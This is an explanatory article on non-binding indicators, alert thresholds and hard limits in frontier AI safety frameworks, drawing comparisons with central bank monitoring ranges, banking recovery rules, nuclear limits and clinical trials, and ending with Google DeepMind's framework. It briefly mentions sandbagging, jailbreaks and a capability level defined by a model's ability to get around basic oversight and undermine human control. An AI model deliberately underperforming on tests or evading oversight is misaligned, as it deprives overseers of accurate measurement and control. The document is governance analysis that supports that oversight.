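# Non-binding indicators and early-warning thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks

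## What is a non-binding indicator, and how does it differ from a hard limit?

In the governance of advanced AI, a non-binding indicator is a measured quantity, such as a test score, with a threshold set in advance. When the quantity reaches that threshold, people have to look again or explain themselves, but the decision stays open. A hard limit is a threshold that, when crossed, requires a stated action, with no discretion over whether to take it. AI companies use both, sometimes in one document, and the two can look alike because both are set before the next model's results are known.

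The models in question are *frontier models*, which *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This document is AGORA's archived copy of pledges that sixteen AI companies made in May 2024. Its definition sets no fixed level of ability. An earlier official wording had "today's most advanced models", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that removing "today's" implies a frontier that moves as models improve.

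A developer finds out what such a model can do largely by testing it. The systematic tests discussed here, called *capability evaluations*, check for dangerous skills, such as attacking computer networks or guiding someone through making a pathogen. Nobody can run the decisive experiment for biological weapons, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes. Researchers would give determined people without expertise a model and basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group. Evaluators have to use substitutes, such as laboratory studies with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material, but these studies are slow and expensive. When the paper was published, evaluators more commonly asked the model questions about chemistry or biology, and answering these is a strictly easier task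 than advising on a weapon.

An easy test is better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that does badly on it is unlikely to manage the real task, provided that the testers got the model's best work. The difference between what a test draws out of a model and what the model can do with better prompting, tools or effort is called the *elicitation gap*. A model that does well may be dangerous, but it may also have memorised similar questions, or have textbook knowledge that is no help with practical laboratory work. A high score is therefore a good reason to run a harder test but, taken alone, a rather weak reason to declare the model dangerous. Much of the case for non-binding indicators, which call for attention but require no further action, rests on this asymmetry.

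### The if-then commitment

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it detects and handles severe risks from its most capable models. The first ones appeared in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's report, dates the practice to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a primer by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) similarly recommended that companies specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause if those mitigations are missing.

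The policies share a form called the *if-then commitment*. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. The Carnegie primer, whose author worked with METR in 2023 to define and promote the idea, credits the name to another paper. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended commitments under that name in *Science* in 2024.

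The primer's example shows how detailed the "if" must be. The model must be able to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A level of ability described in this way is a *capability threshold*. The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) well enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even store it.

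Part of the commitment's appeal was political. People who expected dangerous capabilities soon could support it because they thought it would bring real safeguards, while those who expected them late or never thought it would require little beyond the testing.

The form spread across the industry at the Seoul summit. The signatories committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They also committed to monitor how close a model is to a breach. A company can report that a model is near a threshold only if it has a measure that changes before the model reaches it, so monitoring requires something softer than the thresholds themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts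 twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

### Names for the softer markers

An *indicator* is a measurable quantity that is evidence of something harder to observe. For example, a model's score on a biology test is an indicator of its ability to help a novice build a working weapon.

A *warning level* is a value set short of a capability threshold so that a model reaches it first, and the distance between the two is the *safety buffer*. Google DeepMind calls its warning levels *alert thresholds* and built its framework around them from the start. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised "early warning evaluations" frequent enough to give the company notice before a model reached a threshold.

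A *monitoring range* is a band within which people expect a quantity to stay. If the quantity leaves the band in either direction, the change needs an explanation but does not automatically trigger a correction. Some central banks treat inflation this way. A *soft target* is a public goal that its author intends to reach and reports on, but does not promise to reach.

### Three meanings of "non-binding"

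"Non-binding" can mean that no law enforces a threshold, that crossing it does not determine what happens next, or that whoever wrote it can change it. These are separate properties, and only the second distinguishes an indicator from a hard limit.

The strongest pledge in the Seoul text is not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold. This is a hard limit in that it leaves the company no discretion over what to do, but it is not legally binding, and the signatories themselves call the commitments "voluntary". The limit could also change, because the signatories say that their approaches "may evolve", in which case they will give their reasons in public updates. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records a similar reservation in the company policies it compares.

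The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets a threshold that companies cannot change. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate it, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. But crossing the threshold does not determine whether the model may be sold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports this limited role, arguing that the amount of computation is only a very imperfect proxy for danger and should serve as a first filter.

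A warning level can strictly require a review without dictating what the company decides afterwards. The same paper proposes thresholds that "inform" a decision without determining it. A company that crossed one would have to notify its board or a regulator, or commission a further suite of evaluations. If a statute imposed the duty to notify, the company would have to give notice but could then choose what to do, unless the regulator also had a veto, which the paper raises as another option.

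A developer with no discretion over the required action may still have a good deal of discretion over the finding that triggers it. The Seoul companies, for example, undertake to proceed only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds, so they make that judgment themselves. A numerical score leaves less room for judgment than a described capability does, but someone still has to choose the test and decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities.

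### Four questions to ask of any threshold

An indicator or a hard limit can be based on computation, capability, risk or the performance of safeguards, among other things. The measures closest to actual harm are generally the hardest to take. Computation is easy to count. Capability requires testing and is still an imperfect proxy, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Risk combines the likelihood and the severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers have little incident data from which to estimate such a figure, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates are reliable.

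The paper also sets out a drawback to that argument. Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and a criterion fixed in advance makes this harder, but it also gives them a reason to produce low estimates of risk in the first place. The pressure then shifts from the decision to the measurement, where outsiders may find it more difficult to see. The choice between hard and soft thresholds therefore seems to depend mainly on whether outsiders can better check a company's judgement or its measurements.

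Crossing a threshold can lead to anything from a ban to a note in a file, and one scale can have several thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a plant that exposes a member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must generally reduce the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

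The decision may rest with the engineers who ran the test, an executive, the board, an outside committee or a regulator. In NVIDIA's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, who decides depends on the risk score. Engineering teams document the lower scores, a business unit leader must approve a model at level four, and an independent committee must approve one at level five.

The consequences of disregarding or changing an indicator or limit depend partly on whether it is set by law. A statute can attach penalties, while a voluntary framework may attach only a duty to publish reasons, or just the risk of embarrassment. Even embarrassment requires that someone notice, so a company can ignore a line that nobody can check with almost no consequence, however strict the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies, found commitments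 so vague that outsiders have difficulty telling whether the companies kept them. A company that combined the best practice of all its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

### One score, four uses

Suppose a company tests how well a model can guide a novice through laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, on a scale from 0 to 100. The company has set a threshold of 60, and its new model scores 63. What the company must do next depends on whether it set that threshold as a non-binding indicator or a hard limit.

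| Role of the value 60 | What the company must do at 63 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on release | Withhold the model | Whether to retrain it and test again |
| Automatic trigger for safeguards | Install the named safeguards before release, and wait if they are not ready | When to release after that |
| Warning level | Carry out the promised review, for instance with harder tests and a report to senior management | What to do about the findings, including nothing |
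| Top of a monitoring range of 40 to 60 | Explain why the score left the range | Whether the explanation calls for action |

The automatic trigger is, strictly speaking, also a hard limit, because the company must act when it is met, even though the required action is milder than a ban. Most if-then commitments are of this type, so a reader who takes "hard limit" to mean "stop" will miss most of the hard limits in the frameworks.

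The trigger and the warning level can lead to the same safeguards. A score of 63 is enough under the trigger, but under the warning level people first have to judge what the score means. They may find that the test questions had leaked into the training data and that the model does worse on new ones. If the harder tests are inconclusive, the company may treat the model as having crossed the capability threshold because it cannot rule that out. This is called *precautionary designation*.

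Unlike both, the monitoring range has a lower bound. If the model had scored 31 while beating its predecessor at everything else, it would not have triggered any warning level, but its score would have fallen below the range and needed an explanation. Possible explanations include poor prompting by the testers and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

A soft target applies to a different kind of quantity. Suppose the company aims to keep successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, under 5 percent of attempts, but its own testers succeed 8 percent of the time. The company should publish the figure and say what it will do about missing the target, but it need not withdraw the model. The figure measures the company's protective work, and the company is trying to lower it. The 5 percent target is useful as a goal for engineers, but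 reaching it would not make the model safe. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 5 percent chance each time would more likely than not succeed within fourteen tries (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51).

The company could still make the indicator binding. Suppose a score of 60 triggers safeguards, and the company's own rule forbids release until those safeguards keep the jailbreak rate below 5 percent. A model that scored 63 and had a jailbreak rate of 8 percent could not yet be released.

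## How have central banks and other regulators used soft thresholds?

Central banks used monitoring ranges decades before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. In 1983 the US Federal Reserve had a statistic that it no longer trusted enough to follow but did not want to ignore. It kept publishing a range for the statistic but gave it less weight in decisions.

The statistic was the growth of the money supply. Total spending in an economy equals the quantity of money multiplied by its *velocity*, roughly the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent. This is true by definition, but it helps a central bank only if velocity is predictable. If velocity rises by 3 percent a year and the bank wants spending to grow by 8 percent, it needs money to grow by about 5 percent. American statisticians measure money in several ways. M1 covers cash and the deposits that people spend from directly,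 while M2 and M3 add savings accounts and larger deposits.

### A range for a number that had stopped working

The velocity of M1 rose by an average of 3.2 percent a year between 1950 and 1982, but over the last five quarters of that period it fell at an annual rate of almost 4 percent. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Paul Volcker (1983), told a Senate committee that February that the last significant fall of that length had come in 1954 and was about half as steep. Deregulation was partly responsible, because banks had begun to pay interest on accounts that people could also spend from, so M1, a measure of spending money, now included some savings.

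In 1982 the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American monetary policy, let M1 grow by 8.5 percent, well above its target range. Volcker argued that enforcing the range would have made policy tighter than the committee had intended when it chose the range. He said the circumstances had put "a greater premium on judgment and less 'automaticity' in our operations". But in testimony that August he granted that a simple rule would make policy easy to understand and would help outsiders monitor the Federal Reserve's performance.

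By June 1983 M1 had grown at an annual rate of 13.9 percent since the end of 1982, against a range of 4 to 8 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Objectives for 1983* (1983), a July report to Congress, listed M1 under "monitoring ranges", apart from the broader measures. The FOMC set a new range of 5 to 9 percent for the rest of the year, measured from the second quarter. It judged that the earlier burst of growth was a one-time event that it did not need to reverse but should not let continue for long. Volcker testified that the committee would watch M1 closely but would not give it full weight until it understood velocity better.

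Changing the starting point mattered more than changing the percentages. If M1 is set at 100 for the fourth quarter of 1982, the February range would have put it between 104 and 108 a year later. M1 actually grew at an annual rate of 13.9 percent, reaching nearly 107 by the second quarter of 1983. Annual growth of 5 to 9 percent from there would put it at roughly 109 to 111 by the fourth quarter, so even the bottom of the new range was above the top of the old one.

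Bernanke (2006) recounts in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve* that economists who wanted strict control of money called this practice "base drift". Their complaint was fair, but if velocity really had changed, forcing M1 back to its old path would have squeezed the economy for no good reason. A central bank would have published much the same table whether it was correcting a broken measure or excusing a missed target.

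The FOMC still paid attention to M1. From late May 1983 it supplied bank reserves slightly less freely, and Volcker cited M1's rapid growth as one reason, along with the strength of the recovery. He preferred "limited, timely and potentially reversible measures" to abrupt action later. A warning level is meant to prompt roughly this kind of response, although nobody can say how much M1 contributed to the decision.

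The Federal Reserve stopped setting targets for M1 in 1987 and relied more on M2, which also proved unreliable. In the early 1990s M2 grew so slowly that one of the staff's models, without manual adjustments, would have predicted deflation for 1991 and 1992. The FOMC dropped its remaining ranges after the legal requirement to report them lapsed in 2000. Bernanke, who was chairman by 2006, still thought money growth was worth watching as one source of information among many.

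### Britain and the euro area

The British government began publishing monetary targets in 1976 (Hotson, 2010, *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*). It switched to monitoring ranges in 1992, after sterling dropped out of the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which held European currencies within agreed bands. Norman Lamont, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), told a parliamentary committee in a letter that he was publishing a figure for M4, a broad measure of money, to indicate the growth "beyond which there would be increasing cause for concern" (The Independent, 1992, *Edited highlights from the Chancellor's letter*).

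Lamont, the Chancellor, set these ranges, not the Bank of England. The first range for M4 growth was 4 to 8 percent, but growth soon fell below it, to 3.2 percent in January 1993, as The Herald reported. In his March budget speech (Hansard, 1993), Lamont announced a range of 3 to 9 percent for the rest of the parliament, which would have included January's figure. He also warned that M0, a narrow measure consisting mostly of cash, might rise above its range of 0 to 4 percent, but said he was content with interest rates because the indicators, taken together, supported them.

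A minister who weighs a dozen indicators can usually find one that supports his decision. The Independent reported that Lamont had already had to deny that the framework was "too discretionary, too judgmental and too arbitrary". His best answer was that he had also committed himself to an outcome. The government aimed to keep underlying inflation between 1 and 4 percent, and anyone could check whether it did, regardless of what happened to M0 and M4.

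A later Treasury minister, Angela Knight, told Parliament that the M4 range was "not an operational target" but showed the growth of M4 likely to be consistent with permanently low inflation (Hansard, *Monetary Growth Rate M4*). The Treasury had derived the range from an estimate of velocity, and kept it under review because financial innovation and company mergers could change velocity again. Her explanation was clearer than Lamont's letter, which did not identify the assumption about velocity on which the range depended.

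The European Central Bank (ECB) chose a single value instead of a band. It published *The quantitative reference value for monetary growth* (1998) a month before the euro began, and European Sources Online gives the figure as 4.5 percent annual growth in M3. When it reviewed the value a year later, the ECB (1999) stated that it had made no commitment "to correct mechanistically deviations of monetary growth" from it. Staff would analyse what a deviation implied for prices, alongside a separate assessment of other indicators. In its December 1999 monthly bulletin, the ECB added that the value described growth over several years, so one year's figure would not be conclusive.

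All of this committed the ECB only to explaining money growth in public, so observers could criticize its analysis but could hardly accuse it of breaking a promise.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, gave the best-known explanation of why such measures fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: a pattern observed in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the pattern may be genuine and still depend on the institutions that existed when statisticians collected the data.

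A central bank might notice that bank deposits and spending move together, and restrict deposit growth to restrain spending. Banks and their customers then have a reason to move funds into a new instrument that does the same job but does not count as a deposit. Deposit growth slows as planned, but spending carries on. The earlier correlation was real, but it held when nobody had a reason to avoid deposits.

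Goodhart's law is better known in the form "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". Back of Mind's *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* attributes that version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and argues that it cannot be right as it stands. Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting, so he clearly did not oppose all targets. One way to reconcile this with his law is that low inflation is close to what a central bank actually wants, while money growth is only a proxy for it. People can get round a money target without affecting inflation, but it is much harder to meet an inflation target without lowering inflation, although the price index also has flaws.

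Bernanke doubts that Goodhart's law explains much of the American case, because the Federal Reserve never systematically exploited the link between money and spending, except perhaps between 1979 and 1982. The link broke down anyway, which he attributes mainly to deregulation and financial innovation. Equations for M1 began to fail in the mid-1970s, just as the FOMC started to specify growth ranges. The Governor's lecture in the Bank of England's *Evolution of the monetary framework* (1996) describes a more basic problem in Britain, where officials had trouble controlling the monetary aggregates in the first place.

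These causes call for different remedies. Making a target softer reduces the incentive to game it but does not address innovation, which would have happened whether or not anyone was tracking M1. AI test scores can lose their meaning through either gaming or innovation.

### Thresholds that were not triggers

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve added a numerical threshold to its guidance on interest rates, which had been near zero for years. In the statement Beckner quotes, the FOMC expected to keep rates there "at least as long as" unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, the committee's inflation projection for one to two years ahead was no more than half a percentage point above its 2 percent goal, and the public's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. Unemployment had been 7.7 percent in November, as Total Investor's *Fed to Hold Rates Down Until Jobless Rate Is Below 6.5%*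 (2012) noted.

Bernanke insisted that 6.5 percent unemployment was a threshold at which the committee would *consider* raising rates, The Washington Times (2012) reported. Unlike a trigger, it did not commit the committee to a rise once unemployment reached that level. The firm part of the guidance was that rates would stay low until then, which was meant to reassure borrowers. An AI company's warning level is meant to do nearly the reverse, since it requires little action until a model reaches it and then raises an alarm. The Federal Reserve (2012) recorded one dissent, from Jeffrey Lacker, who objected among other things to how the committee had described the conditions for keeping rates low.

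The Bank of England adopted a similar device in August 2013. Its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) intended not to raise its interest rate from 0.5 percent until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013) list three "knockouts", conditions that would end the guidance early. One applied if the MPC thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be at least half a percentage point above its 2 percent target. The others covered the public's expectations of inflation and threats to financial stability.

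The knockouts did not trigger automatic action either. The Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) stated that there was "no presumption" that a breach would lead to an immediate rise in rates. Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, called a knockout "a prompt for the MPC to reconsider". The Bank therefore had four soft thresholds, one for ending its promise on schedule and three for ending it early.

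Carney also explained that the Bank had chosen unemployment because it did not know how quickly productivity would recover. If productivity grew fast, firms could meet rising demand without hiring many people, unemployment would fall slowly, and the economy could grow for longer without causing inflation. The threshold would then keep rates low for longer without relying on a correct productivity forecast. If productivity grew slowly, unemployment would fall quickly and the MPC would reconsider rates sooner.

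UK unemployment was 7.8 percent in the three months to May 2013, and City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* calculated that reaching 7 percent would take about 750,000 more jobs. Unemployment fell quickly, and by February 2014, six months after the announcement, it was close to the threshold and the Bank had updated its policy, according to Economics Online's *Forward guidance*. The Bank replaced the single number with a broader judgement about spare capacity in the economy. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's projections had not shown its thresholds being met before 2015, according to The MReport. The FOMC dropped its 6.5 percent unemployment threshold in March 2014, shortly before unemployment reached it, and said that it would consider a wide range of information instead.

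Neither bank raised rates at that point. Because both had refused to call their numbers triggers, they did not have to tighten policy just because unemployment had fallen much faster than they expected. But each bank also dropped its number just before unemployment reached it, and by Carney's own reasoning a quick fall in unemployment should have brought a rate rise nearer.

Publishing a threshold can immediately change what other people do, even if it leaves the decision open. Interest rates on sterling bonds rose after the Bank of England announced its guidance. The Bank of England (2013) considered several explanations, including that some investors had expected looser knockouts or an unemployment threshold lower than 7 percent, which would have taken longer to reach.

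### Guided discretion

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted banks to build up extra capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) during credit booms, so that they could draw on it in a downturn. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, created the *countercyclical capital buffer* for this purpose. National authorities set its size.

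The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) offers a formula for the buffer's size based on the credit-to-GDP gap. To find the gap, an authority divides total private credit by national output and subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. The formula gives no buffer while the gap is below 2 percentage points and the maximum buffer once it reaches 10, with a linear increase in between. If credit stands at 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points and the formula gives half the maximum.

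The authority may then depart from the formula's result. The ESRB (2014), the European Union's board for risks to the financial system as a whole, calls this *guided discretion*, in which authorities combine rules with their own judgement. The formula gives a default that others can calculate, so they can at least see when an authority departs from it.

However, different analysts may get different results from the same method. SEACEN, a research centre for Asian central banks, calculated in *Credit Cycles and the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2018) what buffers the method would have given in the past. The results depended on which measure of credit the researchers used and which statistical filter they used to separate the trend from the cycle. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* concedes many of the criticisms of the gap but finds that it has been a robust single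 indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises.

European authorities seem to have made little use of the Basel guide. Döme and Sigmund's *From Official Guidelines to Practice* analysed their decisions since 2014 and found that they followed neither the guide nor the variables that the ESRB recommends. They may have had good reason, since national supervisors see much that a ratio leaves out. But the guide does not seem to have usefully guided their discretion, even though it had a respectable statistical record and the backing of the world's main standard-setter for banks.

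### A breach that compels an answer

European rules require each bank to write a recovery plan, which lists what it could do to restore its finances if it got into trouble, and to choose indicators of when it might need the plan. The European Banking Authority (EBA) describes these indicators as marking the points at which the bank should start escalating the problem internally.

A breach does not oblige a bank to use the plan. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), management may refrain from an action it does not consider appropriate. It may also act before any indicator is breached. Either way, the bank must notify its supervisor of the decision "without delay".

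The rule works because it also applies when a bank decides to do nothing. Under the monetary ranges, an official could let a deviation pass and explain it at the next scheduled hearing. A bank's managers, however, have to make a decision and report it to the supervisor while the supervisor can still object. If the bank later fails, there is a record of who knew what. The directive achieves this without relying on any ratio to determine which remedy a bank should use.

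Banks accept the principle of soft thresholds but object to some of the details. One *Response to consultation on draft revised Guidelines on recovery plans indicators* agreed with the EBA that no indicator should automatically trigger a recovery measure, but argued that not every breach warranted escalation and notification. Another response to the same consultation said that alerting a bank's management body within 24 hours was too burdensome, and that telling the chief executive or finance chief should be enough, particularly for indicators of profitability or market conditions. The objection has some merit, since directors who receive an alert every week will stop reading them. But such an exception could keep alerts from reaching the people they were meant for.

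The EBA also addressed base drift, though not by that name. Supervisors sometimes relax their requirements in a crisis, and a bank might want to relax its indicators to match. The EBA (2021) ruled out automatic recalibration in a systemic crisis. A bank must justify the change and get its supervisor's agreement, whereas the FOMC needed no outside agreement for its change in 1983.

### Limits that require action, and boundaries that advise

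American nuclear reactors have hard limits, called safety limits, on important process variables to protect the physical barriers that guard against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. The Code of Federal Regulations states, "If any safety limit is exceeded, the reactor must be shut down." The operator must also notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review what happened and record the results. It cannot restart the reactor without the commission's formal authorisation (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*).

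Reactors also have warning levels, but these are hard thresholds too. The operator sets automatic protective equipment to act before a variable reaches its safety limit, so no one has to decide first whether the reading is significant. Regulators can be this strict because the variables are closely tied to the harm they want to prevent. Engineers know what excessive pressure does to a vessel, and steel doesn't behave differently because a regulator has started measuring it, whereas people who hold money do.

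Clinical trials are closer to the AI case because the evidence arrives gradually and the first results may mislead. Before a trial begins, researchers set a *stopping boundary*, a statistical value at which an early difference between the treated patients and the control group is strong enough to justify ending the trial. They set it in advance because checking the data repeatedly makes it more likely that an impressive result will appear by chance.

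A data monitoring committee of experts reviews a trial's results as they accumulate and *recommends* to the sponsor, usually a drug company, whether to continue, modify or stop the trial (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). When results cross a boundary, the committee judges what to recommend and can also consider side effects, missing data and results from other trials. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations require such a committee for only one narrow class of study, and the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) is itself labelled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations".

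*FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, a summary of the 2024 draft by the law firm King & Spalding, reports that committees usually need less evidence to recommend stopping a trial early for harm than for benefit. An AI company could adopt the same asymmetry for its tests by starting a review after a modest score but requiring much stronger evidence to end it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

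The central banks had decades of data. By 1943 the Federal Reserve had compiled annual figures for deposits from 1892 and for currency from 1860. Velocity still departed from its trend in 1982, but the records let Volcker show that this was unusual by comparing five bad quarters with thirty years of fairly steady growth. A developer whose dangerous-capability test is two years old has no such baseline. When a score jumps, the developer may be unable to tell whether the model has changed or the test is faulty.

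The Federal Reserve also had to report its growth ranges to Congress. The reports began in 1975, and in 1977 Congress wrote the duty into law, along with the purposes the ranges were supposed to serve: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Bernanke says the ranges evidently failed to constrain policy or reduce inflation, partly because the Federal Reserve did not routinely meet them. But the chairman had to appear before Congress twice a year, and members could ask why the ranges had been missed. By contrast, a company that misses a marker in its own voluntary framework chooses when to explain and to whom.

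Competition may be the largest difference between central banks and AI developers. No rival issues dollars, so the Federal Reserve could tighten policy in May 1983 without losing customers to a more relaxed central bank. An AI developer that delays a model for extra tests may lose sales, staff and investors to a company that does not. Commercial banks are a better comparison because they compete with one another and choose many of their own indicators. Largely for that reason, European law requires them to notify a supervisor when an indicator is breached.

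An interest-rate committee that has misread an indicator can also change course at its next meeting, at some economic cost, but a developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Waiting to see what an indicator means is therefore much riskier when deciding whether to publish weights than it was with M1.

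## Where do AI companies' frameworks place their warning levels?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use warning levels that prompt closer examination of a model, but they place them at different points relative to the capability threshold. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds slightly below a capability threshold, so an alert means that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. OpenAI sets *indicative thresholds* for its automated tests, and a score above one means that the model may already have reached the capability threshold. Neither company's framework gives the test scores for these thresholds.

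### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, in April 2026. The company calls its capability thresholds *Critical Capability Levels* (CCLs). To define one, it works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. It has CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research.

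Google runs a *critical capability assessment* on a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. A later version needs a full assessment only if its gains could undermine the earlier case for its safety. After a round of post-training (refinement after the main training), staff check whether the new version is materially better than the last fully assessed one. They consider factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run shortened versions of the dangerous-capability tests. Google can also skip the assessment for a small release, for example to a few trusted testers, if its "appropriate governance function" accepts the risk.

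The quick check is therefore also an important soft threshold. If a new version improved a lot at virology but hardly at all on general benchmarks, and nobody ran the shortened tests, the company might never run the full tests that would have caught the change.

The core of the full assessment is a set of *early warning evaluations*, each aimed at a particular threat scenario. They are mainly meant to show how far the model is from a critical capability level (CCL). Testers try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing time, so that they measure both what the model can do on its own and what people will be able to build with it.

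The timing of these assessments determines where an alert threshold goes. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as "marginally earlier" than the CCL, and it is meant to flag that a model might reach the CCL before the company's next full assessment. The safety buffer is in effect a length of time, so the faster models improve, the more ability it covers. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the threshold.

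It is harder to say what has to cross the threshold. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described a set of evaluations with a specific alert threshold, which seems to mean a score. In version 3.1, the threshold "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information". This may well make the alerts more accurate, because experts can discount a score inflated by leaked test questions or notice a worrying ability that no test covers. It also means two people at the company could look at the same results and disagree about whether there has been an alert.

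### What follows an alert

Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind commits to assessing how close the model is to the CCL and analysing the risk, with help from internal and external experts "as needed". The findings go into a response plan. Most plans will focus on security measures that keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, and on deployment safeguards such as safety training and monitoring. The company describes the plans as preparation for future models that reach the CCL, so the model that triggered the alert may need very little action.

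If the company finds that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the response plan may include "updating the alert threshold". The framework does not specify whether the threshold would be raised or lowered, but in this case it would presumably be raised.

There is a decent argument for moving the threshold, because if it stayed where it was, every later model would set it off too and people would soon stop paying attention. But moving it has the same drawback as the Federal Reserve's base drift, since outsiders could not tell whether the company had corrected its threshold or just grown careless. Version 2.0 had a more cautious option, which was to add further assessments for a model still far from a CCL to flag when it might need stronger mitigations.

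An alert does not stop a release either. Under version 3.1, a model found to be below all the company's capability thresholds counts as an acceptable risk, so it can set off an alert, be reviewed and then be released unchanged. Version 2.0 mentioned that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate mitigations were available. Version 3.1 omits that sentence but still forbids the external release of a model that has reached a CCL until someone at the company has accepted the remaining risk.

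Google DeepMind's framework has also become less clear about who approves a response plan. Version 2.0 named three councils as examples, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 refers only to the "appropriate governance function". A member of the research group GovAI complains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the new governance section does not identify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

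### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also added *Tracked Capability Levels* (TCLs), capability thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". The new levels should help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, according to an April 2026 addition to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post on the previous version.

A model at a TCL is already somewhat dangerous, whereas an alert threshold is a sign that a model is getting close to something dangerous. The two are easy to confuse because a model might reach either before it reaches a CCL. Before Google DeepMind releases a model at a TCL, it must assess the risk that remains after mitigation and find it acceptable. For a model at a CCL, it must also write a *safety case*, an argument that others can assess for why the risk is now low enough. In the hypothetical biology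 test with the score of 63, a TCL is closer to the automatic trigger for safeguards than to the warning level, though the company chooses the safeguards later.

Google DeepMind has defined only two TCLs so far. A model reaches the CBRN level if its help to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. It reaches the other, *Stealth and Situational Awareness*, if it can work out relevant details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight so well that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Cyberattacks and manipulation have no TCL. Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations also measure the distance to a TCL, but the company defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so no alert is due before a model reaches a TCL.

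The stealth level has almost the same definition as a CCL in version 2.0 called "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1". For that CCL, the company proposed automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning in high-stakes deployments. Now that the same ability is a TCL, the company will periodically assess the risk and add safeguards such as monitoring to internal deployments if it finds the risk unacceptable without them.

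The GovAI commentary welcomes TCLs because they add an earlier layer of risk management. That seems right for CBRN threats, but for misalignment, Google has kept the threshold where it was and attached somewhat weaker consequences to it. Google had called its original approach an initial one, though, and the new text covers risks from models that only Google's own staff use.

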